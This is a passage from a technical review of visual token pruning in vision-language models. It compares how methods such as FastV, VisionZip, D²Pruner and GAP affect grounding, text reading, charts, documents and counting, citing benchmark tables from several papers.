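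*Evading Visual Aphasia* (2026) tested how well an early ranking of visual tokens predicts a later one. It took the tokens that FastV would discard at layer 2 of LLaVA-1.5 when keeping 128 of 576, and checked how many were among the 128 most attended in later layers. The share of discarded tokens that were peaked at 13.5%, around layers 20–28. Unrelated rankings would give 22%, so the early ranking predicts the later one, but only weakly.

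### The same tokens, deleted before the first layer

Surprisingly, the model kept 92% of its GQA score and 95% of its POPE score with most of the top of the picture gone. Endo and colleagues considered two explanations. Tokens from the bottom of the image and from the question could have absorbed information about the top during the first three layers. Or the surviving tokens could have been enough to answer the questions without that information.

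The experiment to separate these explanations works as follows:

1. Run FastV as usual and record which visual tokens survive the pruning after layer 3.
2. Start again with the same image and question, but delete all the other visual tokens before the first layer.
3. Compare the scores of the two runs.
4. Run the model once more with no visual tokens at all, to measure the blind score.

Both pruned runs end with the same visual tokens. They differ only in that three layers in the first run processed the whole image. If those layers had saved information needed to answer the questions, the second run would score lower.

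It scored about the same on every benchmark. Endo and colleagues therefore conclude that early transfer doesn't explain the preserved scores and that many of the benchmarks don't require a detailed understanding of the image.

On VizWiz and AI2D, the model did nearly as well without the image, so language priors can account for much of what pruning preserved. On most of the other benchmarks, scores fell substantially without it. Those benchmarks do measure vision, but they don't measure whether a model has kept most of the picture, and a blind test alone would not reveal this.

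On GQA, floor-corrected retention is roughly 81% if LLaVA-1.5-7B's blind score of 37.7 is also about right for Endo and colleagues' model. A set of tokens taken mostly from the bottom of the picture would then have preserved about four fifths of what the image adds to the score.

### Where transfer would have shown up

Equal scores on a benchmark like POPE show that early transfer was unnecessary there, but they leave open whether any took place. If the surviving tokens are enough to answer a question, the answer will be the same whether or not the early layers also copied information from the deleted tokens.

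Grounding benchmarks provide a better test because their questions clearly depend on the deleted tokens. Endo and colleagues ran the same comparison on the four grounding benchmarks, using the ranking without rotary encoding. They did this to find out whether attention at layer 8 picks better tokens than attention at layer 3, but the scores also test for transfer. In the table, "from the start" means the model received only the surviving tokens.

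| Benchmark | Pruned after layer 3 | Same tokens from the start | Pruned after layer 8 | Same tokens from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCID-Ref | 22.9 | 23.8 | 27.1 | 26.7 |
| RefCOCOg | 15.1 | 16.2 | 26.7 | 29.8 |
| RefCOCO+ | 13.3 | 14.5 | 26.4 | 26.8 |
| RefCOCO | 15.3 | 16.3 | 29.2 | 29.8 |

In seven of the eight comparisons, the model did slightly better when it never received the deleted tokens. Even having the whole image for eight layers did not help. This is stronger evidence against useful early transfer than the equal scores on easier benchmarks, because here such transfer could have raised the score a lot.

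Transfer might still have helped a little if deleting tokens partway through also did a little harm, since the two effects could cancel out. By that point, the remaining tokens have adjusted to the presence of the deleted ones, whereas a model that receives fewer tokens from the start avoids this disruption. Still, these scores show no sign of a large benefit from transfer.

### What the surviving tokens contain

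The experiment rules out copying inside the language model, but not inside the image encoder. SigLIP mixes information across patches, so a token from the bottom of the image may contain information about the top. The result therefore doesn't quite show that the questions can be answered from the bottom of the image alone. The deleted tokens may have been redundant because the encoder had already spread their content to the remaining tokens.

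Covering part of the picture before encoding prevents early layers from saving the hidden information. In two of Lan and colleagues' models, this lowered POPE scores far more than deleting the same share of tokens did. The matching test for FastV would be to black out exactly the patches it discards and compare the score with the pre-removal run.

The positions of the kept tokens could also leak a little information about the image, because FastV chose them in a run that had access to the whole image and the question. They can't reveal much, since FastV mostly keeps tokens from the bottom of the image whatever it shows. The ranking without rotary encoding responds more to content, so its choices could leak more.

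All of these results come from one language model. In their supplement, Endo and colleagues also tested a version that combines SigLIP with a second encoder, DINOv2. With the same pruning after layer 3, its average grounding score was 27.2, compared with 5.9 for SigLIP alone, while GQA and POPE scores were within two points of the original model's. How much grounding suffers therefore depends heavily on the encoder. DINOv2 may spread information about objects more widely, or its features may lead FastV to keep better tokens. Endo and colleagues did not report the pre-removal comparison for this version.

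### Evidence for and against early transfer

*Lifting the Veil on Visual Information Flow in MLLMs* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) makes the strongest claim for early transfer. It concludes that most of the visual information enters the question's tokens in the shallow layers. Yin and colleagues stopped those tokens from attending to the image in some layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B and checked how often the model's answers changed. Blocking the first five layers had a large effect, much larger than blocking the last five. Blocking attention between the image and random tokens had little effect.

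That conclusion is stronger than the comparison supports. One would expect the model to need the image least in the last five layers, so a larger effect in the first five doesn't show that the early layers matter more than the middle ones. Yin and colleagues also describe setting the blocked attention weights to zero. Unless the remaining weights are scaled up to compensate, this weakens the layer's output as well as removing the visual information. The weakening would be greatest in the early layers, where the image receives more attention.

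*HiDrop* (Wu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reached the opposite conclusion about the same model. It paired each question with different images and compared the vectors for the question's words. In the shallow layers, these vectors were almost identical whichever image the model received. They began to differ clearly only in the middle layers. But even a small difference between vectors could matter, for example by separating "yes" from "no", so this measurement alone doesn't rule out early transfer.

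Wu and colleagues then trained a version of LLaVA-1.5-7B that receives no visual tokens until layer 9, prunes them over the following layers, and drops the rest at layer 25. It uses an average of only 64 visual tokens per layer, yet kept 98.3% of the original's accuracy over eleven benchmarks. The early layers evidently aren't necessary for reading the image. But a model trained without early access to the image may learn to do in later layers what the original does in early ones, so the result doesn't show how the original works.

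He, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran the later experiment closest to Endo and colleagues', in *From Token Importance to Conditional Removability*. They chose the quarter of the visual tokens that received the least attention from other visual tokens at a deep layer. They then deleted these same tokens either before the language model or at layer 0, 2, 4 or 8, and measured how much the probabilities of the answer's words changed. The table gives the average change as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical.

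| Model and benchmark | Deleted before the language model | At layer 2 | At layer 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, MME | 0.00028 | 0.00015 | 0.00008 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, TextVQA | 0.00094 | 0.00055 | 0.00039 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, MME | 0.00256 | 0.00225 | 0.00125 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, TextVQA | 0.00344 | 0.00289 | 0.00176 |

Deleting visual tokens later shifted the answers less in both models. Waiting until layer 2 reduced the shift by 41–49% in LLaVA-1.5 but only 12–16% in Qwen3.5. So the tokens influence the others in the first few layers, before they are deleted, which seems to contradict Endo and colleagues.

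The two results are compatible because the shifts are tiny. Even the largest average shift, 0.00344, would seldom change an answer, so it wouldn't show up in a benchmark score. The shifts also may not come from information in the picture. Deleting any token, even an empty one, increases the attention that the remaining tokens receive, which changes the output of every later layer. Finally, He and colleagues deleted a quarter of the tokens, chosen because they received little attention, while FastV deleted three quarters, including many needed to answer the grounding questions.

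### Transfer in the middle layers

Most of the other evidence suggests that the transfer happens later. Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, stopped all the tokens after the image from attending to a particular object, four layers at a time. This impaired naming and locating the object most when applied to the early-to-middle layers of LLaVA-1.5 and the middle-to-late layers of InternVL3.5-8B. They also took the output of individual attention heads from a run with the object present and inserted it into a run where the object had been painted out. The heads that best restored the right answer were mainly in layers 11–16 of LLaVA and 16–22 of InternVL. FastV normally prunes long before any of these layers.

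The task affects whether the question's words pick up the information at all. In the experiments by Salazar and colleagues, the words picked it up at intermediate layers for spatial relations, but not for object names when the model answered freely. When the prompt listed the possible answers, the text tokens in the middle layers mattered for object names too. A multiple-choice benchmark may therefore involve more transfer than an open question about the same picture. For open questions about an image's main object, *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* likewise found no significant transfer to the question's words.

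Zhou and colleagues studied the last token of the prompt, from which the model produces its answer. They used pairs of pictures that differed in a count, such as an ostrich with two legs and an edited one with three. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, moving this token's vector from one picture's run to the other's had a negligible effect at layers 4–10 and a clear effect only from about layer 27 of 36. This doesn't rule out earlier transfer to other words in the prompt, since they moved only the last token's vector. The model also got most of the edited pictures wrong, so the result may not describe how it answers easier questions.

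By the middle of the network, the transfer of visual information to the text tokens can be nearly complete. *When Token Pruning is Worse than Random* removed every visual token at layer 16 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, and the MME score stayed close to the original. The text tokens must already have held what the questions required, since no visual tokens were left for good selection to explain the score. The layer at which removal becomes safe seems to vary with the benchmark and the test. Wu and colleagues found that removing all the visual tokens in the middle layers of the same model was catastrophic and became harmless only after about layer 24.

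When Endo and colleagues pruned 75% of the tokens after layer 16 instead of layer 3, scores hardly fell, even on grounding. They attribute this to better selection, since attention at layer 16 picks out the relevant object. But by then the model has also had 16 layers to move information from the discarded tokens into others. A test could separate these explanations by giving the model, from the start, only the tokens that survive pruning at layer 16. If the score held, selection would be enough to explain the result, and if it fell, transfer would account for the difference.

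### Scrambled positions

Endo and colleagues also tested how much each benchmark depends on the image's layout. They kept all the visual tokens but shuffled their position numbers, so the language model received every patch without its correct position.

The average grounding score fell from 53.2 to 8.0, and TextVQA fell from 54.9 to 44.1. The other seven benchmarks lost between 0.8 and 4.1 points. POPE lost the least, which makes sense because an object can still be recognized when the patches around it are out of order. The small losses on GQA and VSR are more surprising, since many of their questions are about where things are. VSR's 4.1-point loss is nearly a third of the model's margin over guessing, but GQA fell only from 63.3 to 60.3.

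Schaumlöffel and colleagues found the same split in three other models when they shuffled the visual tokens themselves. Their second task was to list the objects in the picture.

| Model | Grounding, original | Grounding, shuffled | Listing objects, original | Listing objects, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 35.3 | 1.9 | 58.1 | 62.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 47.0 | 0.3 | 65.3 | 67.0 |
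| InternVL3.5-8B | 72.6 | 4.7 | 83.3 | 81.2 |

Shuffling only the tokens inside the object's outline barely affected grounding in the two LLaVA models but roughly halved InternVL's score. The LLaVA models apparently find an object's edges from the area its tokens cover, and the arrangement of the parts inside matters little.

The encoder's output supplies little of this layout. Schaumlöffel and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict each token's place in the grid from its vector. The classifiers worked well in the encoder's early layers and poorly at its end, except at the corners of the image. Their accuracy rose again inside the language model, peaking around layer 12 in LLaVA-1.5-7B and layer 7 in InternVL3.5. The language model seems to rebuild the grid largely from the order of the tokens.

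A pruning method can therefore ruin grounding even if it keeps the right tokens. In tests by Endo and colleagues, VisionZip and a similar method, FasterVLM, averaged 8.5 and 5.7 on grounding, about as low as the unpruned model with shuffled positions, although both scored at least 85 on POPE. Endo and colleagues suspect that lost position information is the cause, because neither method preserves the tokens' original positions. FastV does preserve them, so its failure at grounding must come from the tokens it deletes.

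## Losses on text, charts, documents, counting and object location

In Endo and colleagues' experiments, pruning visual tokens hurt performance most when the model had to draw boxes around objects. Pruning also does heavy damage when a model has to read text, charts or documents. The answers in all of these tasks depend on a few small patches of the image, and a model can't infer them from the general scene or the wording of the question. For example, a model can guess that a street scene contains cars, but not what is written on their number plates.

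*When Text Matters* gives two examples from Qwen3-VL-8B at a pruning ratio of 80%. ZOO-Prune kept the prominent parts of a calculator but deleted the brand name needed to answer the question. In another picture, SparseVLM kept the phrase "I was the victim" but deleted the number that went with it. Many chart questions require several such details at once. Finding the difference in height between two bars, for example, requires two labels and two values. If each had an independent 80% chance of surviving pruning, all four would survive only 41% of the time.

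### Text and charts

On six general benchmarks, the pruning methods that Liao and colleagues tested kept over 90% of Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy at a pruning ratio of 75%. They did much worse on OCRBench, which tests reading, and on ChartQA, which asks about charts. Without pruning, the model scored 80.7 on OCRBench and 81.6 on ChartQA.

| Benchmark and tokens removed | Downsampling | FastV | VisionZip | PruMerge+ | DART |
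|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCRBench, 75% | 64.9 | 42.0 | 42.1 | 33.9 | 52.5 |
| OCRBench, 88.89% | 48.8 | 25.9 | 25.1 | 22.2 | 41.0 |
| OCRBench, 93.75% | 40.3 | 18.7 | 15.9 | 14.4 | 33.7 |
| OCRBench, 99% | 13.2 | 5.8 | 4.9 | 3.5 | 23.2 |
| ChartQA, 75% | 65.0 | 58.1 | 66.9 | 56.2 | 52.7 |
| ChartQA, 88.89% | 24.8 | 32.9 | 48.4 | 44.2 | 30.8 |
| ChartQA, 93.75% | 12.7 | 20.6 | 28.0 | 30.0 | 19.2 |
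| ChartQA, 99% | 12.1 | 11.9 | 12.8 | 13.9 | 11.8 |

With 75% of the visual tokens removed, FastV kept 52% of the OCRBench score and downsampling kept 80%. Language priors can't have helped much, because three of the four pruning methods scored below 6 when only 1% of the tokens remained.

On ChartQA, downsampling and VisionZip scored nearly the same with 75% of the visual tokens removed, but at 88.89% VisionZip scored almost twice as much, probably because shrinking a chart blurs every label. A digit 12 pixels tall shrinks to six pixels at the 75% reduction and four at 88.89%, which may be too few to tell a 3 from an 8. VisionZip keeps its tokens at full sharpness, and since much of a chart is blank, a ninth of the tokens can cover many of the labels. Liao and colleagues give a similar explanation, that pruning can selectively keep text and numbers while downsampling loses detail everywhere.

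The sorted questions support this. At the 88.89% ratio, VisionZip answered 49.7% of the ChartQA questions that the model got right with the full image but wrong with the downsampled one. Guessing could explain only a small part of that, because every method scored only about 12% at the 99% ratio. Corrected for a floor of 12%, retention at the 88.89% ratio is 52% for VisionZip and 18% for downsampling.

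On OCRBench, downsampling beat every pruning method until the reduction reached 99%, although the same explanation ought to apply there. The reason may be that many OCRBench pictures are crops of a single word, with no blank background to discard and letters large enough to stay legible when shrunk. Liao and colleagues also never shrank a picture below four tokens, so the smallest crops probably lost a smaller share of their tokens than the nominal reduction. The loss from pruning therefore depends on how the text fills the picture as well as on whether the task involves reading.

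### Documents and infographics

DocVQA contains questions about scanned pages, and InfographicVQA contains questions about posters that combine text, figures and drawings. In *D²Pruner*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested their own method of the same name on DocVQA, ChartQA and POPE, using Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Method | DocVQA, 75% pruned | DocVQA, 90% pruned | ChartQA, 75% pruned | ChartQA, 90% pruned | POPE, 75% pruned | POPE, 90% pruned |
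|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 91.0 | 91.0 | 77.4 | 77.4 | 87.7 | 87.7 |
| FastV | 71.3 | 36.9 | 63.7 | 38.6 | 81.5 | 65.5 |
| DART | 53.0 | 30.1 | 49.4 | 33.0 | 82.5 | 71.3 |
| DivPrune | 73.9 | 49.3 | 58.8 | 39.3 | 84.0 | 78.0 |
| D²Pruner | 81.1 | 57.5 | 68.4 | 52.0 | 85.2 | 78.3 |

The contrast is clearest for DART, which lost five points on POPE but 38 on DocVQA when 75% of visual tokens were removed. Even D²Pruner, the best of the four methods, lost more than a third of its DocVQA score at 90% removal.

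*When Text Matters* reports a similar pattern for the newer Qwen3-VL-4B. The table gives the lowest and highest scores among six pruning methods and includes MMMU for comparison.

| Pruning ratio | TextVQA | ChartQA | InfographicVQA | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.3 | 82.9 | 77.4 | 46.2 |
| 70% | 64.8–77.6 | 45.6–75.9 | 37.8–61.3 | 43.3–45.4 |
| 80% | 48.2–74.9 | 28.7–71.2 | 30.6–53.7 | 42.4–45.1 |
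| 90% | 30.7–69.3 | 15.6–55.7 | 25.5–43.5 | 39.2–44.1 |

At 90% pruning, the gap between the best and worst methods is five points on MMMU and 40 on ChartQA, so the choice of tokens matters far more when the answer is a printed number. The paper's own method does best on ChartQA and InfographicVQA at every ratio. It prunes some tokens before the language model and makes the final choice in the middle layers, where attention from the question better indicates the relevant region. Making that choice a quarter of the way through the model, with the same amount of token processing, lowered average retention at 80% pruning from 92.8% to 84.9% across three models.

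*QCPruner* (He, Liang and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of the selection rule by giving every rule the same relevance scores and pruning at the same layer of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, keeping 128 of 1,296 tokens. Taking the highest-scoring tokens preserved 69.6% of the original performance over seven benchmarks, including ChartQA, OCRBench and TextVQA. The paper's own rule preserved 92.8%. It favours tokens that represent relevant parts of the picture not yet covered, whereas taking the highest-scoring tokens can select only near-copies of one relevant patch. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, with 64 of 576 tokens kept and a set of mostly general benchmarks, the same change raised retention only from 96.5% to 98.6%.

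The most recent results come from *Disagree to Prune*, which tested nine pruning methods on InternVL3-38B. Three of them use a smaller vision-language model to guide the pruning, including SGL, which ranks tokens by the attention of a small model that has processed the whole image, and PRUDENT, the paper's own method.

| Tokens kept | DocVQA, six unguided methods | DocVQA, SGL | DocVQA, PRUDENT | InfographicVQA, six unguided methods | InfographicVQA, SGL | InfographicVQA, PRUDENT |
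|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 93.4 | 93.4 | 93.4 | 77.4 | 77.4 | 77.4 |
| 10% | 26.2–38.8 | 87.9 | 91.1 | 32.3–35.4 | 64.9 | 68.2 |
| 5% | 17.8–26.9 | 85.0 | 88.4 | 29.7–32.8 | 60.0 | 63.9 |
| 2.5% | 12.9–19.5 | 81.5 | 85.5 | 27.9–30.0 | 54.4 | 57.6 |

PRUDENT spends more tokens on the questions that pruning is likely to spoil. For an average budget K, it works as follows:

1. The large model answers every question with K/2 of the tokens.
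2. A small model answers from the full picture.
3. Where the two answers differ, the large model tries again with 2K, for up to a quarter of the questions.

The large model uses K/2 + ¼ × 2K = K on average. At the tightest budget, 2.5%, the first answer uses 1% and up to 30% of questions get a second try. Other rules apply when either model's answers are unreliable or too long to compare, but the average stays the same.

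With 2.5% of the tokens, PRUDENT kept 92% of the DocVQA score, but each question was handled separately. Answering a question about an invoice's total requires the tokens that show the total, and answering one about its date requires others. The result therefore suggests that most of the page is irrelevant to any single question, not that it is redundant. The small model also has to process the whole picture, so the system still uses the tokens that the large model never receives.

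*Disagree to Prune* also gives direct evidence that pruning removes text permanently. When an edit changed only the deleted part of a picture, the pruned model's answer rarely changed. It should have changed more often if the encoder had copied the deleted words into the surviving tokens. Pruning can also cause an error without deleting all the visual evidence for the answer. When only 1% of the tokens remained, all of that evidence was gone in about half of the failures on text-rich benchmarks, and some of it survived in the rest.

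InfographicVQA seems to have a higher floor than DocVQA. The six unguided methods choose tokens in very different ways, yet with 2.5% of the tokens they all scored between 27.9 and 30.0. That would make sense if the model can answer about 28% of the questions from the wording and a rough impression of the poster. If the floor is 28, FastV's score of 35.2 with 10% of the tokens is a floor-corrected retention of about 15%, compared with a retained accuracy of 45%. The floor of 28 is an estimate because the paper gives no score without the image.

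### Machine-read text in TextVQA prompts

Older results made reading look much less sensitive to pruning. *RoRA* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists TextVQA scores of 45.3 to 56.3 for LLaVA-1.5-7B with 88.9% of visual tokens pruned, against 58.2 with every token. On Qwen3-VL-8B, pruning 90% lowered the score from 80.9 to between 40.7 and 59.2.

One reason is that LLaVA-1.5's usual TextVQA prompt includes a list of words that software has read from the image. If the question asks for the brand on a bottle and the list contains "Heinz", "tomato" and "57", the model can pick the brand without reading the label. Deleting visual tokens doesn't change the list, so the test then mostly measures whether the model can choose the right word from it.

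Endo and colleagues left the list out and saw a much larger loss. The whole image raises LLaVA-1.5-7B's score by only 16.5 points over the blind score of 41.7 from *MMTok*. With 88.9% of visual tokens removed, FastV scores 47.8. That is 82% of the full-image score, but it keeps only 37% of the points the image adds (its floor-corrected retention). RoRA scores 56.3 and keeps 88% of those points, so a good choice of tokens still preserves most of what the image adds.

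The comparison with Qwen3-VL also reflects a difference between the models. LLaVA-1.5's low input resolution makes small print illegible even before pruning, so pruning can't lower its accuracy on that print by much. Isolating the effect of the list would require pruning one model in the same way with and without it.

### Counting

The evidence on counting is mixed. In Endo and colleagues' tests at a 75% ratio, the score on TallyQA, a benchmark of "how many" questions about photographs, fell by only 3.7%, from 59.3 to 57.1. The small drop is surprising because FastV kept mostly the bottom of the picture, and one would expect the model to miss objects in the parts that were removed.

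Guessing may help explain the small loss on counting, because most photographs that prompt a counting question show only a few of the object, so "one" or "two" is often right. Without TallyQA's blind score, the size of this effect is unknown, but the formula for floor-corrected retention limits it. Retention would be 91% if the blind score were 35 and 85% if it were 45. The blind score would have to be 54.9, less than five points below the full score, for pruning to have destroyed half of what the image adds. Guessing can therefore explain the small loss only if models score almost as well on TallyQA without the images.

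Coarse content is another candidate, since a blurry impression is enough to count two elephants.

Lu and colleagues found a much larger loss on a different counting test, the counting questions in BLINK, a multiple-choice benchmark of visual perception. Qwen3-VL-8B's score fell from 69.1 to 55.0–62.5 when they removed 75% of the visual tokens, and to 45.0–49.2 when they removed 90%, depending on the pruning method. Guessing among four options would score 25, so the model kept 68–85% of its margin over chance at 75% removal and about half of it at 90%. On POPE, the same model lost at most about four points at 75% removal.

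These figures are imprecise because the test is small. The scores are all consistent with 120 questions, which would make each question worth 0.8 points and RoRA's lead over the next-best method at 75% only four questions. The overall drop at 90% is too large to be due to chance. Every method lost at least 20 points, except one that lost slightly less.

BLINK and TallyQA differ in their questions and answer formats, and the two experiments used different models, so the results don't settle whether pruning harms counting in general. A useful test would sort questions by the number and size of the objects. If coarse content is the explanation, pruning should do little harm to counts of two or three large objects and much more to counts of eight small ones.

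### Scoring an object's location

RefCOCO and its variants, RefCOCO+ and RefCOCOg, give the model a description such as "the man in the red shirt" and ask for a box around the right object. The score depends on how well the predicted box overlaps the correct one:

overlap ratio = area that both boxes cover / total area that either box covers

An answer counts as correct only if the ratio exceeds 0.5, so a model can locate an object roughly and still get no credit. If the predicted box has the right size but sits a third of its width too far to the left, the two boxes share two thirds of a box's area and together cover four thirds. The ratio is then 0.5, and the answer fails. For an object three patches wide, this is an error of one patch.

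Wen and colleagues pruned 77.8% of the tokens and tested eight RefCOCO sets. They report that the methods kept between 4.8% and 23.2% of the original performance. But these figures are the plain averages of the pruned scores. The unpruned model averaged 57.8, so the share it kept was higher:

| Method | Average score | Share of the unpruned average |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 57.8 | 100% |
| Random | 23.2 | 40% |
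| Pooling | 22.7 | 39% |
| FastV, windowed | 20.2 | 35% |
| FastV | 18.8 | 33% |
| SparseVLM | 4.8 | 8% |

These are still heavy losses. On general benchmarks at a higher pruning ratio, random dropping kept 89% of LLaVA-1.5's accuracy.

Wen and colleagues see a marked difference between methods that spread tokens evenly over the picture and methods that don't, but the evidence is thin apart from SparseVLM's very low score. Windowed FastV, which spreads its tokens, beat ordinary FastV by only 1.4 points. The scores all look like fractions with a denominator of 101, so each set probably contained about 100 examples, and differences of a point or two could easily be chance.

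### The position-number fault

A low grounding score doesn't always mean that the deleted tokens held the missing information. In *Grounding-Aware Token Pruning*, Chien, Lin and colleagues (2025) deleted 1% of the visual tokens in MiniGPT-v2. Its accuracy on RefCOCO fell from 87.35% to 18.58%, while its GQA score fell only from 59.6 to 58.77. MiniGPT-v2 represents a picture with 256 tokens, so 1% is two or three tokens, which can't have held most of the information about where objects were.

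The cause was the position numbers. A language model numbers its tokens in order, and as Schaumlöffel and colleagues found, it relies largely on that order to work out where each patch belongs. Pruning can spoil the numbering in two ways:

- **Reordering.** A pruning program ranks the tokens by score and may pass them on in that order. The token from the bottom-right corner could then come first and receive the number of the top-left corner. This affects the surviving tokens even if the program deletes almost none.
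- **Shifting.** Even if the tokens stay in order, the program may close the gaps and number the survivors from one. In a grid 24 tokens wide, deleting two tokens from the top row moves every later token two columns to the left. Deleting 24 moves the rest of the picture up a whole row.

To separate the effect of this fault from that of losing tokens, Chien and colleagues reordered or shifted the position numbers in LLaVA-1.5 without deleting any tokens. Either change lowered the RefCOCO score substantially but had little effect on GQA. This agrees with the shuffling experiment by Endo and colleagues, in which grounding collapsed although every visual token was present.

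In a test like Schaumlöffel and colleagues', a classifier correctly identified a token's position 98.4% of the time from the first layer of LLaVA's image encoder, but only 2.6% of the time from layer 23, where LLaVA takes its visual tokens.

The repair, called GAP, deletes the same tokens, but the remaining tokens keep their original numbers. It needs no training and adds almost no time. The first word of the answer took 52.5 milliseconds with GAP and 52.2 without it. The table shows accuracy on RefCOCO's validation set when a method based on the encoder's attention deletes half the tokens. The last column gives the share of the lost accuracy that GAP restored.

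| Model | All tokens | Half deleted | Half deleted, with GAP | Share of loss restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 56.1 | 15.3 | 51.4 | 88% |
| LLaVA-1.6-13B | 87.6 | 56.4 | 75.5 | 61% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 86.0 | 49.2 | 73.5 | 66% |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 88.7 | 2.7 | 68.9 | 77% |
| Shikra | 87.7 | 9.4 | 49.3 | 51% |

In LLaVA-1.5, nearly nine tenths of the apparent damage came from the numbering. GAP restored only half of Shikra's loss, but this was partly because of the choice of tokens. When Chien and colleagues deleted half of the tokens at random, GAP raised Shikra's average retention on the RefCOCO sets from 11% to 90%, MiniGPT-v2's from 4% to 90%, and LLaVA-1.5's from 18% to 80%.

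With the repair, a random half of the tokens is enough for most of the answers, although the results without it would suggest that this half holds almost none of the information needed to locate objects. A collapse in the score can overstate how much information pruning has removed, and a stable score can understate it.

GAP recovers less of the lost accuracy after heavier pruning. When PruMerge+ kept about 25% of LLaVA-1.5's tokens, GAP raised accuracy on the same validation set from 3.6% to 28.7%, about half the original 56.1%. With TRIM, which kept 21%, accuracy rose from 3.2% to 17.9%. The remaining loss may come from missing patches, a poor choice of tokens, or merging, which combines patches from different places into a token that has no single correct position.

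The numbering fault could also have exaggerated some of the losses on text. Reading depends on the order of letters and words, and the TextVQA score fell by a fifth in Endo and colleagues' shuffling test. Chien and colleagues tried GAP on three other question-answering benchmarks, and it changed LLaVA-1.5's scores by about a point at most. They did not test charts or documents. The OCRBench comparison is worth repeating with the original numbers for every method.

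*Nüwa* (2026) makes the broader claim that pruning damages grounding mainly because the model loses a "Global Spatial Reference Frame". It rebuilt the position information for VisionZip and FastV, and the gains were larger when more tokens remained. This fits the results for GAP, since correct position numbers are more useful when there are more patches to place. However, FastV already preserves the original numbers, so the claim can explain FastV's failures only if the gaps between those numbers are themselves a problem for the model, as *Nüwa* suggests.

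### Locating objects with better-chosen tokens

D²Pruner shows how much difference the choice of tokens can make. It starts from the same attention scores as FastV but first corrects them for position bias. Zhang and colleagues ran the model on 1,000 pictures with the same general request for a description and averaged the attention at each position. They then divide the attention for a new question by this average:

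corrected score = attention for this question / average attention at this position

A patch at the bottom of the picture no longer ranks highly just because the model usually attends there. D²Pruner fills 70% of its budget with the tokens that have the highest corrected scores. It chooses the rest one at a time, skipping tokens that are too similar to one it has already picked. In the settings for locating objects, it skips a similar token only if the two patches are neighbours, so two similar objects in different parts of the picture can both be kept.

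The table shows average retained accuracy over eight RefCOCO sets.

| Model and pruning ratio | FastV | DART | DivPrune | D²Pruner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, 25% | 95.1% | 95.1% | 61.7% | 98.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, 50% | 80.4% | 78.5% | 29.0% | 90.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, 60% | 70.8% | 66.9% | 18.8% | 85.9% |
| InternVL-2.5-8B, 50% | 97.3% | 95.5% | 96.0% | 98.4% |
| InternVL-2.5-8B, 75% | 85.6% | 74.3% | 81.0% | 94.7% |
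| InternVL-2.5-8B, 90% | 34.5% | 22.2% | 40.7% | 85.7% |

With 90% of InternVL-2.5's visual tokens removed, FastV kept 88% of the model's performance on general benchmarks but only 35% on RefCOCO, which tests object location. D²Pruner kept 97% on the general benchmarks and 86% on RefCOCO with the same number of tokens, so most of FastV's loss on RefCOCO was avoidable.

DivPrune lost 38% of its score on LLaVA-1.5 after deleting only a quarter of the tokens, but just 4% on InternVL-2.5 after deleting half. The numbering fault would produce such a sharp drop after light pruning. Zhang and colleagues attribute the weakness of methods like DivPrune to ignoring the picture's layout, but they don't report a test with the original position numbers restored. So part of D²Pruner's lead over DivPrune on LLaVA-1.5 may come from how the tokens are numbered rather than which ones are kept.

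On LLaVA-1.5, the results also stop at 60% pruning. Lu and colleagues pruned more with RoRA, which builds on D²Pruner's correction and protects a core of tokens likely to show the object in question. With 144 of the 576 tokens, protecting this core raised average retention on RefCOCO from FastV's 35.4% to 74.4%. With 58 tokens, retention rose only from 9.6% to 17.4%. Adding tokens from the surroundings made almost no difference in either case. A better choice of tokens can recover much of the score at 75% pruning, but RoRA's choice recovers little at 90%. InternVL-2.5's better result at 90% isn't directly comparable, partly because the model splits large pictures into tiles and starts with more tokens.

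PRUDENT, from November 2026, does well on InternVL3-38B with an even smaller share of the tokens. On one of the RefCOCO test sets, the model scored 94.6 with all its tokens and 89.7 with an average of 10% of them. The six methods without a guiding model scored between 26.9 and 55.1. At 2.5%, PRUDENT still scored 72.6, while those six methods all scored below 18.

These scores may make location look easier to preserve than it is. PRUDENT's guide processes the whole picture and the question before choosing tokens, so the tokens it keeps are likely to cluster around the object. The large model could then infer roughly where to draw the box from their positions alone, even if the tokens contained little information. To measure this, an experimenter could replace every kept token with an average visual token without changing its position. Any accuracy above the blind score would then come from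 the guide's choice of positions.

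## How the losses differ between model families

Most pruning results come from LLaVA-1.5 and the Qwen-VL models, and papers prune them in different ways. *Can Visual Input Be Compressed?* compares three model families under the same rules. Its test suite, UniPruneBench, covers ten datasets and ten pruning methods, including random dropping. The models are LLaVA-1.5-7B, two sizes of InternVL3 and two of Qwen2.5-VL, though not every method ran on every model.

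The paper reports the same broad trends in all three families. Random dropping is hard to beat, no method is best everywhere, and heavier pruning causes larger losses. The losses are largest on reading text and small on following instructions, but their size varies widely between families. The table shows the effect of randomly dropping 88.9% of the visual tokens. SEED-Bench-2-Plus asks multiple-choice questions about charts, maps and web pages, and the MME scores are on a scale of 0 to 100.

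| Benchmark | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Loss | InternVL3-8B | Loss | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | 68.2 to 66.2 | 2.9% | 98.1 to 85.0 | 13.3% | 89.0 to 73.0 | 18.0% |
| SEED-Bench-2-Plus | 38.8 to 37.5 | 3.4% | 69.5 to 52.0 | 25.2% | 69.6 to 48.0 | 31.0% |
| POPE | 80.1 to 75.1 | 6.2% | 90.3 to 86.3 | 4.4% | 87.5 to 73.4 | 16.1% |
| MME | 48.1 to 42.3 | 12.1% | 86.4 to 73.1 | 15.4% | 82.5 to 64.1 | 22.3% |
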